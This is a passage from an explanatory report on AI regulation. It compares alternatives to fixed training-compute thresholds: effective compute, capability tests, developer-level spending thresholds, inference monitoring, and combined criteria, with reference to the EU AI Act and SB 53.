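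*Effective compute* would keep the advantages of counting operations while correcting for better methods. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy used it, calling for new tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. If a regulator applied the same efficiency gain to every developer, a fixed threshold in effective compute would be identical to the falling threshold T₀/g^t. It would improve on that threshold only if the regulator measured each developer's efficiency separately. The usual way to measure efficiency is to retrain a model with and without each improvement, which Erben and colleagues point out is prohibitively expensive for leading models. They ask whether regulators could pay for a few such experiments themselves.

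*Capability tests* measure something much closer to what regulators care about. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and laboratories can measure lead directly, so regulators don't need a proxy. For AI, a test could measure how well a model finds software vulnerabilities. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds based on such results promising, but ask which tests are trustworthy enough. The results also come too late for duties that should apply before or during training. An index that combines many tests is harder to manipulate than a single test, but averaging the scores could hide a model that is dangerous in only one subject.

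The Commission has looked into this option. The Joint Research Centre (2025) reports that it assembled outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, working closely with the Commission's AI Office. Besides the study of compute thresholds, the experts wrote a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, a study of safety benchmarks and a study of how many people a model reaches. These could supplement the compute figure or eventually replace it, but no Commission proposal to do either has come to light in 2026.

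*Developer-level thresholds* would regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for rules that apply to the largest AI developers, triggered by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development. This approach avoids arguments about which operations count towards which model. It would also have reflected the growth in OpenAI's research computing, which a compute count for GPT-5 alone would miss, and it covers risks from models that companies use internally and never release.

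The main objection to a threshold based on company size is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of size, citing DeepSeek as a small developer with great influence. A headcount threshold could miss Anthropic and OpenAI, which had few employees by the standards of large businesses, and catch a huge manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. Spending on AI research is a better measure because it ignores the rest of the business. But it would still miss a company that spent little to distill someone else's model, and outsiders would have to trust each company's accounts.

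*Counting inference* would extend the rules to the compute used to run a model. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. But he concluded that none would be adequate against a government determined to evade it. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. And if a developer publishes its model's parameters, people can run the model on their own chips, where no cloud company can measure the compute they use.

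Bommasani and colleagues favour *combined criteria*. They agree with earlier researchers that no single metric suits every AI system, and would use compute, if at all, as an easily applied first filter. If a law covers only models that meet every criterion, each new criterion removes some false positives and adds some false negatives. The opposite happens if meeting any one criterion is enough. SB 53's heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue, so they miss a dangerous model from a small company. The AI Act covers a model that exceeds the compute threshold or that the Commission designates for other reasons.

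The main objection to combining compute flexibly with other criteria is that developers cannot predict whether a model will be covered. A company can calculate its compute before training, but it cannot know how the Commission will weigh benchmark scores against the number of users. The AI Act reduces this problem by using a single compute threshold for most cases and judgement for the exceptions. The threshold still has to be roughly right, because the regulator must find for itself any dangerous models that fall below it.
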